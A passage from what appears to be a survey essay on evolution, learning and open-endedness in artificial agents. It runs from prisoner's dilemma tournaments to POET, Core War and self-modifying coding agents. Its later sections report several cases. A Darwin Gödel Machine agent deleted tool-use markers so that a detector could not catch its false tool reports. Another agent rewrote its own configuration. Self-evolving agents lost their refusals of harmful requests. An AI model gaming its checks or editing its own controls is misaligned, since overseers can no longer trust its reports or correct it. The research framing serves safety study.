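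What replaces extortion is often a forgiving strategy. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study generous scripts, which cooperate fully with each other and take the larger loss when cooperation breaks down. If a generous player falls some distance short of the score for mutual cooperation, its opponent falls short by a fraction $\chi$ of that distance. Under weak selection, no mutant has an advantage in replacing a generous script in a population of $N$ players if

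$$\frac{N+1}{2N-1}\le\chi<1.$$

With 100 players, the opponent must suffer at least about half of the generous player's loss. A more forgiving script lets exploiters in.

Stewart and Plotkin's simulated populations moved from extortion to generosity. When the simulations allowed all strategies that remember one round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the generous scripts that meet this condition than chance would predict. Very small populations were an exception. With only two players, for instance, selection favors whichever one outscores the other, which suits an extortioner.

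The failure of extortion in these populations shows that Press and Dyson's result for a pair of players cannot be used to predict which lineage will take over a population. It is not evidence that learners do better than scripted players, because every player in these populations follows a script.

### Training against a library of hand-written strategies

Search algorithms can find good scripts without algebra. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies to score well against more than 170 opponents, including many famous hand-written ones. They used evolutionary algorithms and particle swarms, in which candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. Every trained strategy won standard tournaments against the full set of opponents. In tournaments with random errors, the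 trained strategies shared the top places with one human-designed strategy.

Harper and colleagues trained their strategies before the tournaments, using what they call reinforcement learning. The strategies did not learn during play, and neither did the Quake3 players that Priesterjahn and colleagues bred. Harper and colleagues' strategies also competed against the same opponents they had trained on. The result is therefore good evidence that automated search beats human design when the opponents are known in advance, but weaker evidence about how the winners would do against new opponents.

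### The social learning tournament

In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) describe a tournament they organised in which all the players learned but competed with different ways of learning. They offered a €10,000 prize and received 104 entries, mostly from academics in many disciplines, though high-school students wrote the strategy that came tenth.

The simulated world contained 100 possible behaviours, each with its own payoff. Most payoffs were low and a few were high, and any of them could change between rounds. In each round, an agent made one of three moves. With Innovate, it learned a new behaviour, chosen at random, and its correct payoff. With Observe, it saw a behaviour another agent was performing, with possible errors in both the behaviour and the payoff. With Exploit, it performed a behaviour it already knew, and only this move earned anything.

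Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in every round. The offspring of another agent replaced each one that died, and an agent's chance of being the parent was proportional to its average payoff per round of life. Offspring inherited the parent's strategy, apart from occasional mutations, but had to acquire behaviours for themselves, so inheritance was Baldwinian. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of each simulation.

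Strategies first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed all together. The winner, discountmachine, and the runner-up both learned almost entirely by observing, which the organisers had not expected. Observing took as much time as innovating and was less accurate, and 53 per cent of observations in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour.

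Copying won because the agents being copied had already filtered their behaviours. An agent that knows several behaviours performs the one it estimates to have the highest payoff. Payoffs followed an exponential distribution, so the best of three random behaviours has an average payoff of about 1.83 times the mean (1 + 1/2 + 1/3). An innovator learns one random behaviour, whose average payoff is just the mean. When Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from this filtering, copying did poorly.

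Discountmachine was also good at judging when its information was out of date. It estimated the present value of a behaviour that had paid $w$ when it last learned about it, $i$ rounds earlier, as

$$w_{\text{expected}}=w(1-p)^i+\bar w\left[1-(1-p)^i\right],$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round and $\bar w$ is the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose a behaviour paid 10, the average is 2 and $p$ is 0.1. After ten rounds, the estimate has fallen to about 4.8. Successful strategies in general spent little time learning and concentrated it in periods when payoffs had just dropped.

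Rendell and colleagues then rewrote discountmachine so that it could learn only by innovating, and it came last among the finalists. In direct contests with the original, this version established itself only when each payoff had about a 50 per cent chance of changing per round.

The tournament compares fixed, hand-written rules for learning. It provides little evidence about whether learning beats not learning, because an agent that never learned would have had no behavior to perform.

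### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread through a population without raising its average fitness.

Suppose that knowing the right behaviour is worth 1 unit of fitness. Individual learners always find it but lose 0.2 in the process, which leaves them with a fitness of 0.8. Copiers learn from a random member of the previous generation without losing any fitness. In 10 per cent of generations, the environment changes and everything learned earlier becomes wrong.

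When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is a learner with the right behaviour, so they are right 90 per cent of the time. Their fitness is 0.9 and they spread. As they do, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may have been out of date for generations. If copiers make up a fraction $x$ of the population, their average fitness is

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-x)}{1-0.9\,x}.$$

The copiers' fitness falls to 0.8 when $x$ is 5/9. Copiers then have no advantage over learners, so they stop spreading. Learners still have a fitness of 0.8 because copying does not affect them. The population's average fitness is therefore the same as before the first copier appeared.

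The tournament results were worse than the paradox predicts. Rendell and colleagues ran each finalist in a population of its own and found that the highest-ranked strategies tended to have the lowest average payoff. Some lower-ranked strategies earned more alone than the mixed population did. These strategies innovated more, but heavy copiers could invade their populations, exploit their discoveries and lower the average payoff. Strategies that only copied still found some new behaviours alone through copying errors, and their payoffs fell without those errors.

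*Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that early theory treated copiers as parasites on information, while later models found conditions in which copying benefits the whole population. It also reports that people in laboratory experiments tend to copy less than would be best for them. Economic theory predicts a similar free-rider problem, in which everyone waits for others to explore, but *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes the experimental evidence as mixed.

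### Language models join the tournament

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into evolutionary tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma against ten classic scripts. Most tournaments had 24 players, two for each strategy or model. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round. Before each move, a model received a prompt that included this probability, the payoffs and the history of the current match. The model had to explain its choice, and it had no memory of other matches.

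After each of the five phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied the number of copies of each player by the square of its score relative to the average and rounded to the nearest whole number. The table shows the final number of copies of each player, and the share of moves on which it cooperated, in the tournaments with the more advanced pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The Bayesian player is a script that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and responds accordingly.

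| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini: copies (cooperation) | GPT-4o mini: copies (cooperation) | Bayesian: copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (85%) | 3 (88%) | 7 |
| 25% | 2 (77%) | 2 (87%) | 2 |
| 75% | 16 (2%) | 0 (96%) | 0 |
| 10%, with random players added | 3 (84%) | 2 (87%) | 4 |

A hand-written program therefore clearly won the ordinary 10 per cent tournament. It is also a learning agent within each match, because it updates its estimate of the opponent with experience, although a person wrote the update rule.

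Nothing changed in the 25 per cent tournament, and Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that this length of game produces a stable balance. Rounding could also explain the result, because a player with two copies needed to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third, and about 13 per cent below average to lose one. Rounding erased smaller differences at the end of each phase, so they could never build up. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies could be luck.

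Gemini's success in the 75 per cent tournament is too large to dismiss that way, but it is poor evidence of adaptation during play. Three quarters of those matches would have ended after one round, before either player could learn anything about the other. Gemini defected almost every time. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round. The tournament did not include a script that always defects, but one would presumably have done as well as Gemini.

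### Adaptation or patterns from training?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reasoned about the game and did not just recall the literature. Matches ended at random and some opponents were other language models, so no published answer fitted the situation exactly. Gemini and GPT-4o mini received identical prompts but played differently. In a sample of their explanations, both models discussed the opponent's behaviour about three quarters of the time, and Gemini usually considered how soon the match might end.

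These observations are evidence against word-for-word recall, but they do not show learning. Gemini defected more when the prompt gave a higher chance of the game ending. This was a response to different instructions and required no experience of play. Textbooks also recommend defecting when a game is nearly over. GPT-4o mini had the same information, but in one explanation it mentioned the 75 per cent chance of ending and then chose to cooperate to build trust.

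Within a match, both models responded to what the opponent had just done. In the 10 per cent tournament, Gemini cooperated 99 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and 3 per cent of the time after the opponent had exploited it. Tit-for-tat responds similarly without learning. A script with Gemini's response rates would be a useful control. If it scored as well as Gemini against the same opponents, there would be no reason to think Gemini had worked out whom it was playing.

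Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran a tournament in which most players were language models, and Gemini cooperated on 92.5 per cent of moves. They suggest that Gemini realised its opponents were not simple programs. But a player that nearly always returns cooperation will cooperate more when its opponents do, whether or not it recognises what kind of players they are.

The models probably brought general habits of play from training and applied them to the numbers and recent moves they were shown. Their weights did not change and their notes did not carry over from one match to the next, so all change between phases came from copying.

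In newer work, the language model often writes a strategy and a program plays it. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write strategies with three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and turn them into Python code. Populations of 12 agents, each using strategies of one attitude, then evolved until only one attitude was left. The players were scripts, so none of them adapted during play.

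When the three attitudes started equally common and no errors occurred, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the other two, the neutral attitude was slightly ahead. Aggressive strategies did better when errors occurred. Zúñiga Bolívar also ran populations that started with eight aggressive agents out of 12. The aggressive agents would take over in 67 per cent of these runs by chance alone. With the standard prompt, Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 12 per cent of runs without errors and in 60 per cent when a tenth of moves flipped at random.

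Some prompts described the game openly, and others disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation. In the equal, error-free populations, the disguise made aggressive takeovers more common for all four models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they rose from 2 to 24 per cent of runs. If the models had worked out their strategies from the payoffs alone, the wording should have mattered much less. The vocabulary of game theory may prompt cooperative strategies that the models learned in training.

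Differences between developers' models also suggest habits formed in training. Zúñiga Bolívar found that a model's developer predicted the outcome better than its generation did, and *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports differences between Chinese laboratories' models. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports cooperation without adaptation in a different game, a collective-risk dilemma, where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

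A tournament in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gives models more opportunity to learn. The language model Kimi-K2 writes programs to play for it, and opponents can read each program before choosing their strategies for later rounds. Some prompts tell the model that it may write misleading code. Each program is a script, but the model that rewrites it could learn from earlier rounds. An experimenter could test this by running the same tournament without giving the model the record of those rounds, then comparing the later programs.

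## Long runs that test for lasting novelty

Tournaments like those between language models can show which of the available strategies wins, but not whether evolution would keep producing new ones. Researchers need much longer runs to test that, and a way to tell real novelty from endless small variations.

### Tierra and Avida

Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, began with an ancestor of 80 instructions. The programs shared one memory and competed for processor time. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest.

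One common kind of parasite had only 45 instructions because it had lost its copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Its short length let it reproduce quickly, but only while hosts were nearby. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes the arms race that followed between parasites and hyperparasites, which exploit the parasites. None of these programs learned, so copying errors and selection produced the whole ecology.

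Invention then slowed. Later programs mostly did the same things with fewer instructions or in less time. One likely reason is that Tierra selected for little besides copying.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes Avida, a system that gave each organism private memory and a place on a grid, and rewarded organisms that performed logical operations on numbers. In a 2003 Avida experiment, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine such operations with extra processor time. The hardest was to compare two numbers bit by bit and report where they matched. Organisms that could do this evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, where the simpler operations earned nothing, none evolved.

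Like Thomsen and Rasmussen's ten-bit agents, Avida's organisms could improve one step at a time without learning. But the list of rewards also limited what could evolve. Once an organism performs all nine rewarded operations, selection can only make it faster or more efficient. The experimenters could reward a tenth operation, but then some of the novelty would come from them.

### Comparing a run with its shadow

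Counting new genomes is a poor test of lasting novelty, because mutation produces new genomes even when selection does nothing. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed activity statistics to separate the two. The researcher first chooses what to track, such as genomes or single genes, and gives each one a counter. In a simple version, the counter for genome $i$ goes up by one in every time step in which at least one agent carries that genome:

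$$a_i(t)=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}[\,i\text{ is present at time }\tau\,].$$

The researcher then runs a "neutral shadow" of the same population. Whenever an agent reproduces or dies in the real run, a randomly chosen agent does the same in the shadow. Mutation works the same way in both, so a genome in the shadow can last a long time only by luck.

Suppose that 99 per cent of the shadow's genomes disappear before their counters reach 500. A genome in the real run that reaches 2,000 has probably lasted because it was useful. The researcher can count how many new genomes pass 500 in each period. If many more pass it than in the shadow, even late in the run, evolution is still producing useful new genomes.

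In 1997, Bedau, Packard and colleagues reported that activity kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they examined. In 2001, Alastair Channon reported that his simulated world Geb had passed the test. Passing shows that new components keep lasting longer than chance would allow, but they may still be minor variations on one way of life. The result can also change if the researcher tracks genes instead of whole genomes.

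### When getting closer leads nowhere

Search can also stall long before it runs out of possibilities, because the score favours the wrong candidates. Lehman and Stanley (2011) call this deception in *Abandoning Objectives*. In their best-known example, a simulated robot must find a goal in a maze. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the maze as having dead ends and the robot as having six sensors for walls and four for the direction of the goal.

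Suppose robots score higher the closer they finish to the goal. One robot finishes 10 units away, in a dead end behind a wall. Another finishes 60 units away, but on the only route to the goal. Selection keeps the first robot and discards the second, and the first robot's descendants crowd into the dead end.

Novelty search drops the distance score and rewards robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty of robot $x$ is its average distance, in behaviour, from the $k$ most similar robots in the population and in an archive of past ones:

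$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th most similar robot and $d$ measures the difference between two behaviours. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is where it finishes. The first robot to reach the dead end scores well, but the hundredth scores almost nothing, so selection starts to favour robots that finish elsewhere, including those on the right route.

Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than a score based on the objective, both in mazes and in a task where a two-legged robot had to walk. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports results from 100 runs of each method in a particularly deceptive maze. Novelty search found 48 solutions, and surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on earlier generations, found 67. The objective score did no better than random search,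 as neither found a solution.

Mazes suit novelty search because a robot's finishing position has only two coordinates, so a population that keeps spreading out will eventually reach the goal. In a task with far more ways to behave, the search could spend a very long time finding new behaviors that fail. The designer also still decides which differences count. When novelty is measured by finishing position, two robots that reach the same spot by different routes are treated as identical. The deceptive maze remains a standard test, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) again uses finishing positions to measure novelty.

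### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

Even a perfect search of a maze ends once the robots have reached every part of it. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) therefore evolves the problems too. It pairs each obstacle course with a simulated two-legged walker controlled by a neural network. It starts with flat ground and a random network, then repeats three steps.

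**New courses.** Once a walker scores at least 200 points on its course, POET can copy the course and randomly change features such as stump height, gap width or ground roughness. It keeps a new course only if the walker paired with it scores between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy, and it gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones. POET keeps at most 20 courses active and removes the oldest to make room for new ones.

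Each walker trains on its own course. In each training step, POET tests 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the original's weights towards the alterations that scored well.

POET regularly tests whether each walker can transfer to the other courses, both unchanged and after one step of training there. If the walker does better than a course's current walker, POET replaces the current one with a copy of it.

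In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, a copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it often stumbled at first but eventually learned to stand and jump over them. At iteration 1,175, a copy of this improved walker returned to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. After further training, the improved walker scored 349 points on the flat course, compared with 309 for the crouching walker given the same amount of training.

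In each of three runs, POET attempted about 19,000 such transfers, and roughly half succeeded in replacing a walker. Without transfers, it solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved. To succeed, a walker had to finish the course with at least 230 points. The table shows the best result of five attempts, each with up to 16,000 training steps.

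| Main obstacle | Best score from direct training | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | 230 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 | 230 |
| High stumps | 13.6 | 230 |

The directly trained walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles, because falling lost them 100 points. Stopping was safe but useless, and training got stuck there because small changes made the score worse. This is the same problem as the dead end in the maze, but with agents that learn.

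Gradual training did better. Wang and colleagues started walkers on flat ground and changed the terrain towards the target in small steps, using as much computation as POET had. These walkers often managed the easiest class of target but fell short on the harder ones. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with a second training method, which also did much worse than POET on courses from the middle and end of POET's runs.

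All of these comparisons favour POET because they use only courses it had already solved. If someone else had chosen the courses in advance, POET might never have produced them, and Wang and colleagues accept that it cannot guarantee reaching a particular target. The results are good evidence that direct training misses solutions that exist, but weaker evidence that POET is the best way to solve a given problem.

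### What learning adds, and what runs out

Learning did help POET make its courses harder. An earlier system, minimal criterion coevolution, evolves mazes and maze-solvers together but does not train a solver on a particular maze. It discards any new maze that no current solver can already get through. POET can keep a course that defeats every walker, provided the course's walker scores at least 50, because training may do the rest. A new course also starts with a copy of an already trained walker, so inheritance is Lamarckian. (The network does not change while a walker is crossing a course, so each scored attempt tests a frozen agent.)

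But learning did not keep the novelty going. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had found a satisfying way to measure unbounded innovation, and proposed counting the new courses that a system creates and solves. A course counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard compared with the abilities of all the walkers so far, including retired ones, and if some walker later solves it. By this count, the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Its few obstacle types allowed only a limited number of useful combinations.

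Enhanced POET uses a small evolving network to generate the ground, so it can produce almost any shape. The old method of comparing courses by the sizes of their obstacles no longer worked, so the new version compares how the walkers rank on each course. A walker that holds one leg high wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among tall stumps, so the two courses count as different. The number of new courses was still rising after 60,000 iterations, although slightly more slowly after the first 30,000.

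Both versions train their walkers with the same method, so better learning does not explain the difference. Changes to how the system compares courses and transfers walkers probably don't explain much of it either. When Wang and colleagues tried each change with the old obstacles, the courses were about as varied and difficult as before. The richer supply of terrain seems to matter most. Wang and colleagues still expect Enhanced POET to run out of new courses eventually, because its walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground.

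### Programs that must beat earlier winners

An opponent that keeps improving is another possible source of new problems. Kumar and colleagues tested this in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a memory, typically of 8,000 cells. The last warrior running wins. A warrior can kill another by placing an illegal instruction where the other will execute it.

Random changes usually break programs like these, so a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and edits them. The model receives a warrior's code and an instruction to improve it, but not the warrior's battle results. Neither the model's weights nor the warriors' strategies change through learning. In each round, Digital Red Queen selects for warriors that do well against the winners of all previous rounds, then adds the best one to that group.

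Within each round, the search groups warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they touch. A warrior competes only with others in its group, so one early success cannot take over the search. Results got worse when Kumar and colleagues removed this grouping.

They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors that people had written. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 283 of them. On average, however, a single evolved warrior managed this against only 27.9 per cent, which suggests that each had adapted narrowly to its own opponent. (Without evolution, a warrior written by the model beat 1.7 per cent on average.)

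The full process, with many rounds, began from 96 different human-written warriors. To measure progress, Kumar and colleagues matched the winners of each round against 317 human-written warriors. Three things happened:

- Later winners beat or tied with more of these opponents, although they had not evolved against them.
- Winners from separate runs became more alike in their results against those opponents, and changed less from one round to the next.
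- Their code stayed as varied as before.

Having new warriors compete against more of the earlier winners also reduced cycling, which Simione and Nolfi had studied in their robots. When new warriors faced up to ten earlier winners instead of one, there were 77 per cent fewer cases in which warrior A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

So the arms race produced better all-round fighters, but with less and less novelty in how they performed. Some of the slowdown follows from the design, because the newest opponent makes up half the competition in the second round but only 10% in the tenth, so each round changes the problem less than the last. This shrinking share cannot explain why separate runs grew more alike, since they began with different opponents. But all the runs used the same language model and scoring rule, and the model's tendencies could have pushed them in the same direction. Repeating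 the experiment with several models would help test this.

The convergence was also weak. Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs, and they estimated that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The convergence is also in the warriors' results, and two warriors can beat the same opponents with different tactics. A useful control would pick each round's winner at random, much as Bedau and Packard's shadow picks parents. If the code varied just as much without selection, its variety would be weak evidence that evolution was still producing anything new.

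Researchers also use language models to judge novelty. A distance formula rewards any difference, including pointless ones, so some systems use a "model of interestingness" to estimate what people would find new and worthwhile. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, warn that such a model may not match people's values and may fill the search with results that are new but uninformative or misleading. A fixed model also gives the search another score set by the designer. If it scores a useful first step too low because the step looks unpromising, the search can stall as it did in the maze. Other researchers use language models to vary the agents themselves, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

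### Testing a system that is meant to surprise

A system that keeps producing novelty will eventually produce things that nobody has tested. Ecoffet and colleagues compare its designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets rules and incentives but does not choose the products. The system may reward something other than what the designer wants, and agents that learn may pursue something different from both. For example, evolution rewarded humans for reproducing but gave them hunger and other desires that only tended to help them reproduce. Those desires can now lead to obesity.

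Sheth and colleagues base their argument on Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, under which some later output will always be harder for testers to predict from what they know now. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that testers at time $t$ expect from output $A$, and $\varepsilon$ the most they will accept. A safety check at time $t$ fails to cover the future if

$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\varepsilon\quad\text{for some } t<t'<t^*.$$

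Sheth and colleagues conclude that testing must continue for as long as the system runs, because approving its next design does not mean approving the designs it produces much later.

Novelty makes such a failure possible, but not necessarily likely. Nobody can predict the exact shape of the next obstacle course in POET, but it will be a line of ground in a two-dimensional simulation and cannot hurt anyone. Sheth and colleagues also say that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a loss of alignment with human values.

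The main reply is that designers still choose the environment and the filter. Wang and colleagues chose the obstacles and the scores that a new course had to produce. Core War's programs are written for an artificial machine and cannot run outside it. People have also shaped living things without being able to predict each new generation. Ecoffet and colleagues mention foxes that breeders made tame in only 30 generations. They also mention the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest. The toads did great ecological damage and failed to control the pest. The breeders decided which foxes had offspring, but nobody had that control over the toads.

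A filter helps only with what it measures, as Ofria found when his organisms behaved differently while being tested. The system must also be unable to alter the filter. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, a language-model agent, set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Its users noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

Stricter control may also leave a system less to discover. The original POET's short list of obstacles made its courses easy to foresee, but also caused it to run out of new ones. Sheth and colleagues propose keeping a system's exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, or limiting how much each output may differ from the last. They argue that speed, novelty and safety cannot all be maximised at once, but they do not measure the trade-offs. Hughes and colleagues think researchers should work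 on safety and open-endedness together, partly because the solutions may depend on how a system is built.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest an experiment that could begin to measure the trade-off. A novelty search would look for as many new ways of moving a robot as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Comparing its discoveries with those of an unrestricted search would show how much novelty the safety rule prevents, at least in that simulated world.

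## Language-model agents that modify themselves under selection

Digital Red Queen used a language model to rewrite warriors that could not rewrite themselves. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. Its own tools and instructions are also code, so it can improve them, and the improved version can then try to improve them further.

### How the loop works

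Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe such an agent at time $t$ as a combination of four parts that can change:

$$\mathcal{A}_t=(\Theta_t,\ \mathcal{M}_t,\ \mathcal{T}_t,\ \mathcal{W}_t).$$

The agent can update its model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which covers the order of its steps and how it divides work among several models. In each cycle, the agent attempts a task and receives feedback. A proposal step turns the record of the attempt into a set of possible updates. A selection step then picks one or none, based on how useful each update is estimated to be and whether the system is allowed to adopt it. The next cycle starts from the resulting agent.

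The proposed updates supply variation, choosing among them is selection, and carrying the updated state forward is inheritance. Some systems change a single agent in place, so an accepted update replaces the previous version and a rejected one leaves no descendants. Others keep many versions, and selection also determines which of them are used to produce new ones.

The inheritance is Lamarckian because the changes respond to the agent's experience and the next version starts with them. For example, if an agent fails a task because its editing tool can only overwrite whole files, the record of that failure can lead directly to a better tool, which all later versions in that lineage inherit.

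In many of these systems, however, each version's code stays the same while a benchmark scores it, so each version is a frozen trained agent and only the lineage learns. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an exception, Live-SWE-Agent, which is a learning agent because it rewrites its own tools while it works.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

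The system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The agent uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each cycle, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A second language model reads the record of the parent's attempts at a task and writes a request for one new feature. The parent then adds this feature to a copy of its code, and the copy becomes its child.

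Each child first attempts ten benchmark tasks, and promising ones attempt more. The system discards children that no longer run or can no longer edit code. It adds all the others to an archive, even those that score worse than their parents. In an 80-cycle run, about half the children were added.

An agent with score $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, and $n_i$ working children has a chance of becoming a parent proportional to

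$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, compared with about 0.05 for a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. This gives weak lineages a chance to recover. On one benchmark, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

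The agents cannot change the archive or the formula for choosing parents, and people chose the benchmark that determines fitness. The system is therefore a clear case of the breeder scenario.

The table shows the best scores, published in 2025, on two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The starting agent solved 20 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and 14 per cent of Polyglot.

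| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the newest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Much of the improvement did not depend on agents getting better at modifying code. The system gained 30 points on SWE-bench when improved agents made the changes, and it still gained 19 when the starting agent made all of them.

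The last row exaggerates the value of the archive because that version also lacked selection on the score. It kept the newest working agent whether or not it scored better than its parent. The version that always chose the highest scorer is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that exploring weaker lineages added about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeats for the reduced versions. A run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the second or fourth version in the table.

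Choosing the best of many agents on a small test also inflates the winner's score, because the highest score is partly due to luck. The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the starting agent's score was almost unchanged at 14.2 per cent, but the winner's fell from 38.0 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench score also comes from a subset of tasks.

The improvement partly carried over to other settings. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot did barely better there than the starting agent when the researchers replaced the original model with others. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8 per cent, compared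 with 35.6 per cent for the starting agent.

### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used the system to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given very long input, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and even made up the results.

To detect such false reports, the researchers made the agent's code add markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitated these records in its own text would copy the markers too, so markers in the model's own text revealed a false report. Agents scored up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, for avoiding false reports and using tools properly. They were told to leave the markers alone and could not see the code that checked for them.

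Over 150 cycles, one agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem, for instance by deleting claims about tools that had not run. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, by removing the markers from the records. The detector then had nothing to find, but the model could still make false reports.

The edit looks like ordinary tidying, and a comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". Whatever led the model to make the edit, an agent that made no false reports and one whose false reports were undetectable would get the same score. Ofria's organisms passed their test in a similar way, though they had no language in which to form a plan. The researchers found that agents exploited the score more often when they could see the checking code, but hiding it did not solve the problem.

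### Later systems

The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects parents by the estimated performance of each agent's whole lineage rather than by the agent's own benchmark score, because an agent that scores well may produce poor descendants. This measure is closer to biological fitness, although people still choose the benchmark.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, another 2026 system, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well, and that its improvements carried over between fields. Lo and Zhao mention AIDE², a 2026 AI research agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and evaluates the results.

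The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes what counts as success the most, because its evaluators evolve together with its agents. The University of Cambridge article *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that the team considers the work preliminary and wants to test it in longer searches. An evolving evaluator could keep setting new problems after agents have mastered the old ones. It also makes scores from different times harder to compare, since a higher score may come from a better agent or from easier evaluation.

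### When self-improvement makes agents less safe

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for changes an agent makes to itself that lead to unintended harm. The study tested changes to each of the four parts of an agent.

Models that updated their weights by training on self-generated tasks became less safe. In two of these models, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A further round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

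Memory had a larger effect. A coding agent called SE-Agent worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote summaries of the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code without these summaries, but only 54.4 per cent with them in its context. It produced working harmful code for 0.6 per cent of requests without the summaries and 20.6 per cent with them; in the remaining quarter of cases with summaries, it neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9 per cent.

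A search over workflows also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The search program, AFlow, looked for the workflow that scored best on ordinary programming tasks. The drop is easier to explain here, since the winning workflow had the model make three attempts and then chose among them.

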